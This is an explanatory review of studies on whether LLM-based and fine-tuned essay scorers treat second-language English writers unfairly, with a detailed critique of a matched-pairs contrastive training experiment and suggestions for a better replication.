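Teachers can now ask a chatbot for a score without training a model. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), Yang, Raković and colleagues gave GPT-4o 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six topics. In separate sessions, they asked it to score each essay and to guess whether the writer was a native English speaker.

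GPT-4o gave a definite answer about the writer's first language for nearly 99 percent of the essays, and on average 82 percent of these answers were right. However, 90 percent of the writers were native speakers, so always answering "native" would have been right more often. GPT-4o beat this rule on only one topic, distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native and it was right 86 percent of the time. It gave a definite answer about gender for only 8 percent of essays, and about 92 percent of those answers were right.

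The model's scores agreed moderately with human scores, with an overall QWK of 0.629. For essays where the model had correctly identified the writer's language background, its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. For the remaining essays, it was 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers. Yang and colleagues conclude that scoring bias is more pronounced when the model correctly identifies a student's first language.

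But this does not show that GPT-4o used a guess about the writer when it scored the essay, because a scorer that reacted to grammar and never considered the writer's background could produce the same result. Dividing the essays by whether the guess was right also sorts them by style. Correctly identified essays look like the work of the writer's own group, so the native and non-native essays among them differ sharply in language. Wrongly identified essays look like the work of the other group.

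The direction of the shift is also unclear. In a regression on the scoring errors, correct identification changed the error by 0.50 points more for non-native writers than for native ones. Some of the average errors are negative, so the errors must be signed. A positive coefficient therefore means a shift in one direction, but not necessarily larger errors.

Plasencia-Calaña (2025), in *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring*, compared GPT-4o-mini with models trained on PERSUADE essays. The trained models were usually more accurate. On essays about driverless cars, for example, the best of them had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for GPT-4o-mini without examples. Both kinds of model had different error rates for English learners than for other students. The largest gap, 0.75, was for a trained model on essays about seeking multiple opinions.

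That figure is probably not meaningful. On this topic, demographic data alone predicted the human scores with a QWK of 0.81, about as well as BERT did from the essay text in the 2024 comparison. Student background is very unlikely to predict scores that well, so a fault in the data is more likely. Yang and colleagues left this topic out of their GPT-4o study, apparently because demographic information was missing.

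### Gaps between first languages

Comparing native speakers with everyone else can hide differences among second-language writers. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used Google's Gemma 3, fine-tuned on 480 essays about other topics, to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. There were 1,100 essays for each of 11 first languages. The model put 77.8 percent of the essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as the human raters did.

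Within each band assigned by human raters, the model gave higher scores to writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish than to those whose first language was Japanese, Korean or Chinese. The difference was about 0.2 points on a five-point scale in the low band and about 0.3 in the other two. For high-band essays, the model agreed with the raters for 86 percent of German speakers but only 52 percent of Japanese speakers.

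The make-up of the training essays doesn't explain the gap. Chinese speakers wrote more of them than speakers of any other language, but the model still scored their essays below average for their band. Gayed also reports that in an earlier study, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 overrated German speakers, so the problem may not be specific to Gemma.

Part of the gap may reflect real differences in quality. The high band covers scores from 4 to 5, and the European writers in it may have been nearer the top. Gayed could not check this because the public data contain only the bands. A rough estimate can be made from the share of essays in each band. If scores in each region follow a normal curve, the European essays should be about 0.1 points better in the medium band and hardly better at all in the low band. Rating error could add to this, but real differences in quality probably explain only part of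 the gap. The rest could come from features of the writing that human raters weigh differently. Because the TOEFL tests English, those features may or may not be relevant to the score. Settling the question would require new ratings of some of the essays.

### Changing the language but not the content

A more direct test is to rewrite the same answer in different English and see whether the score changes. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once with non-native phrasing. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, graded every version from 1 to 10, with instructions to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, writing style or non-standard English.

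The table shows how many points the essays lost on average compared with the original version.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six losses in essay scores were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, the only significant loss was the 0.40 points Qwen deducted for non-native phrasing in mathematics. Essays lost at least twice as many points for non-native phrasing as for grammar errors, so the models were not simply counting mistakes.

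Comparing each answer with a rewritten version of itself gives better evidence that language affects the score than comparing different students' essays. But the essay results come from only 20 originals, all written by the researchers, and rewriting can accidentally weaken an argument. Human graders who don't know the study's purpose could read both versions to check whether their content is equal.

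A scoring system can be much less sensitive to language if its designers define precisely what it should look for. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a system built on GPT-5 models that scores students' responses to workplace and study dilemmas. The language model checks each response for specific behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict. A regression trained on human ratings then converts the results into a score from 1 to 5. When the researchers randomly changed 30 percent of the characters in 545 responses, the text became barely legible, but the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98.

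However, random typing errors are not typical of second-language writing, and 80 percent of the students were native speakers or equivalent. The study also used a different language model and task from Jadhav and colleagues' study, so it cannot show that the list of behaviours made the difference. These studies appeared in 2026 but mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025, which are well behind the best now available.

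Science answers are usually shorter than essays and depend less on language. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, fine-tuned BERT to score answers to 21 questions from California's eighth-grade science test on a scale from 0 to 2. They then compared the gap between English learners and other students in the machine scores with the gap in the human scores. These are the median gaps for models trained on the natural mix of students:

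| English learners who answered each question | Questions | Gap in human scores | Gap in machine scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| About 1,000 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| About 200 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between the human and machine gaps in any of these rows. With only five questions, the lowest p-value their test can give is 0.0625, so no difference could have been significant. The similar medians are better evidence than the test result.

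In the group of questions with the fewest learners, a model trained only on English learners reduced the gap to 0.14 points, but its median accuracy was 54 percent, compared with 76 percent for the model trained on the natural mix. A developer who looked only at the gap would choose the less accurate model. A model can also match the gap in human scores and still be biased. Guo and colleagues cite a study of writing tests in which an automated system added no new bias against English learners but reproduced the bias of human raters.

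### Training on matched pairs

Fan and Yun, both high-school students, tried to train a model to represent essays of equal quality similarly, whoever wrote them. They combined about 24,300 argumentative essays from the ASAP 2.0 collection, about 3,300 of them by second-language writers, with about 6,500 essays from ELLIPSE, all by English learners. They converted all human scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 80 percent of the essays for training.

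The training examples are groups of three essays. The anchor A can be any essay. The positive example P comes from the other language group and has a human score within 0.02 of the anchor's. The negative example N can come from either group, but its score differs by more than 0.20. The model, DeBERTa-v3, turns each essay into a list of numbers, and training minimises

$$L = \max\big(0,\; d(A,P) - d(A,N) + 1\big)$$

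where d is the distance between two lists. If the matched essay is at a distance of 2.0 and the mismatched one at 2.5, the loss is 0.5. It falls to zero once the mismatched essay is at least 1 further away than the matched one. After this stage, the researchers trained a small regression on top of the model to predict the scores.

The fairness gap is the difference between the average errors for native and second-language writers on essays that human raters scored above 0.8. A gap of 0.103 is about half a point on a six-point scale.

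| Training method | QWK | Gap among strong essays |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.728 | 0.103 |
| Reweighting | 0.732 | 0.094 |
| Adversary | 0.701 | 0.071 |
| Contrastive training without matched scores | 0.739 | 0.081 |
| Matched pairs, native anchors only | 0.741 | 0.081 |
| Matched pairs, both directions | 0.756 | 0.062 |

Matched pairs reduced the gap by 40 percent and increased agreement with the human scores. The adversary reduced the gap by 31 percent but lowered agreement.

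### Why accuracy and fairness could both improve

A misleading shortcut can make a model both less accurate and less fair. Suppose a model has learned that non-native phrasing usually means a weak essay. Human raters give a second-language writer's excellent essay a 5, but the model gives it 4.4. If matched training places the essay close to native speakers' essays that also scored 5, the prediction might rise to 4.7. This would halve both the model's error and the gap between its scores for this writer and for a native speaker whose essay it correctly scores as a 5.

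Removing the shortcut raises QWK only if the shortcut mispredicts the human scores. If the raters had also taken off 0.6 points for the phrasing, rightly or wrongly, removing it would have lowered QWK.

Matching on scores is also more selective than adversarial training. Adversarial training pushes the model to make all second-language essays look like essays by native speakers, even if the two groups differ in average quality. Matching only requires essays with the same score to look similar, so one group can still have more weak essays than the other. A perfect scorer could meet this requirement, just as a perfect predictor meets equalized odds.

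Fan and Yun looked for the shortcut in 214 second-language essays that the standard model had underrated and the new model scored higher. Sentences in these essays averaged 21.8 words, compared with 16.2 for all second-language essays, and had more subordinate clauses. The researchers conclude that the standard model had treated complex sentences as grammatical errors.

The comparison does not establish this. Underrated essays are those with human scores above the model's predictions, so the 214 essays were probably better than average. Better essays tend to have longer sentences and fewer errors, regardless of how the model scores them. It would be more useful to compare the 214 essays with second-language essays that had the same human scores but were not underrated.

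### Problems with the experiment

The largest problem is that language group is confounded with essay collection. All the native speakers' essays come from ASAP 2.0, while about two-thirds of the second-language essays come from ELLIPSE. ELLIPSE scores measure proficiency in English and ASAP 2.0 scores measure argumentative writing based on sources, so a score of 0.8 may not represent the same quality in both. The model may therefore have learned to ignore differences between the two collections, and the gap may partly reflect how well it handles ELLIPSE. Reporting the gap for ASAP 2.0 alone would show how much of it remains within one collection.

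The gain in QWK may be unrelated to language groups. The groups of three essays teach the model to arrange essays by human score, which is useful training for any scoring model. The matched model also had an extra stage of training, then eight rounds of score training instead of the standard model's five. Contrastive training without matched scores had already raised QWK from 0.728 to 0.739. The comparison lacks a control model trained on the same kind of groups, with equal scores for the anchor and the positive example but without regard to who wrote them. If that model also reached a QWK of 0.756, removing a shortcut would not explain the gain.

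Fan and Yun report that the gap fell by 40 percent when the scores in a matched pair could differ by up to 0.02, but by only 34 percent with a limit of 0.01. They attribute the smaller drop to having fewer pairs. But if ASAP 2.0 scores are whole points from 1 to 6 and ELLIPSE scores are half points from 1 to 5, no two scores on the common scale differ by between 0.01 and 0.02, so both limits would select the same pairs. The difference between 40 and 34 percent would then have to come from something else, such as chance.

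The adversary was tested at only one setting, λ = 0.1. A lower value might have reduced accuracy less, and a higher one might have narrowed the gap further. The result therefore shows that matched pairs beat this adversary, not that they beat adversarial training in general. The three training runs per method measure variation from the random starting point, but not from using different essays.

Matching also assumes that the human scores are fair. Suppose raters take half a point off every second-language essay for phrasing that shouldn't count under the rubric. An essay that deserves a 4.5 then gets a 4 and is paired in training with a native speaker's essay that deserves a 4. The model learns the raters' bias, and the measured gap can fall to zero even though every second-language writer still loses half a point.

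Random rating errors shift the target in the opposite direction. Under the earlier assumptions, a perfect scorer would show a gap of 0.2 standard deviations at equal human scores. If scores on the 0-to-1 scale have a standard deviation of about 0.2, that gap equals 0.04. Reducing the measured gap from 0.062 to zero could then mean overrating strong second-language essays.

The matched model lowers scores by about 0.03 on average, or 0.15 points on a six-point scale. A smaller gap could mean that strong second-language essays scored higher, that strong native essays scored lower, or both. The 214 essays show that some second-language writers gained, but the published gap does not show how each group's average score changed. Fan and Yun propose recalibrating the scores afterwards. Adding 0.03 to every score would not change the gap, but a school that set its pass mark using the old scores would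 need this correction before using the new model.

### What a replication would need

A replication should start with native and second-language essays on the same topics, scored by the same raters with the same rubric. Three of the PERSUADE topics in the 2024 comparison each have about 400 to 600 essays by English learners, though fewer of these will be strong. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, comparing 100 strong second-language essays with 400 native ones gives a margin of error of about 0.02 for the gap, which is small enough to detect a change the size of the one Fan and Yun report. The training and test essays should cover different topics, to show whether the improvement carries over to a new one.

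The researchers should compare the model that uses matched pairs with a model that ignores language group and with models trained against adversaries of several strengths. They should use validation essays to choose the settings, and report the gap between groups and each group's average error before and after recalibration.

New human ratings would help separate relevant language features from irrelevant ones. At least two raters should score each essay for argument and, separately, for English. Averaging their scores would reduce random error. The researchers could check the raters for bias by having an editor correct the language of some essays without changing the argument, then giving the two versions to different raters. If the corrected versions got higher marks for argument, the original argument scores would be a poor basis for matching.

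Rewritten essays can test the finished model in the same way. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of automated peer review, produced native-style and non-native-style versions of research papers, both in grammatical English, and checked that the scientific content had not changed. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that researchers at Dalhousie University wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning in four varieties of English. They asked language models about tenants and roommates rather than essays, but the design would also work for several kinds of second-language English.

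When a test worsens an essay's grammar without changing its argument, a model meant to score English should give a lower mark, but a model meant to score argument should give the same one.
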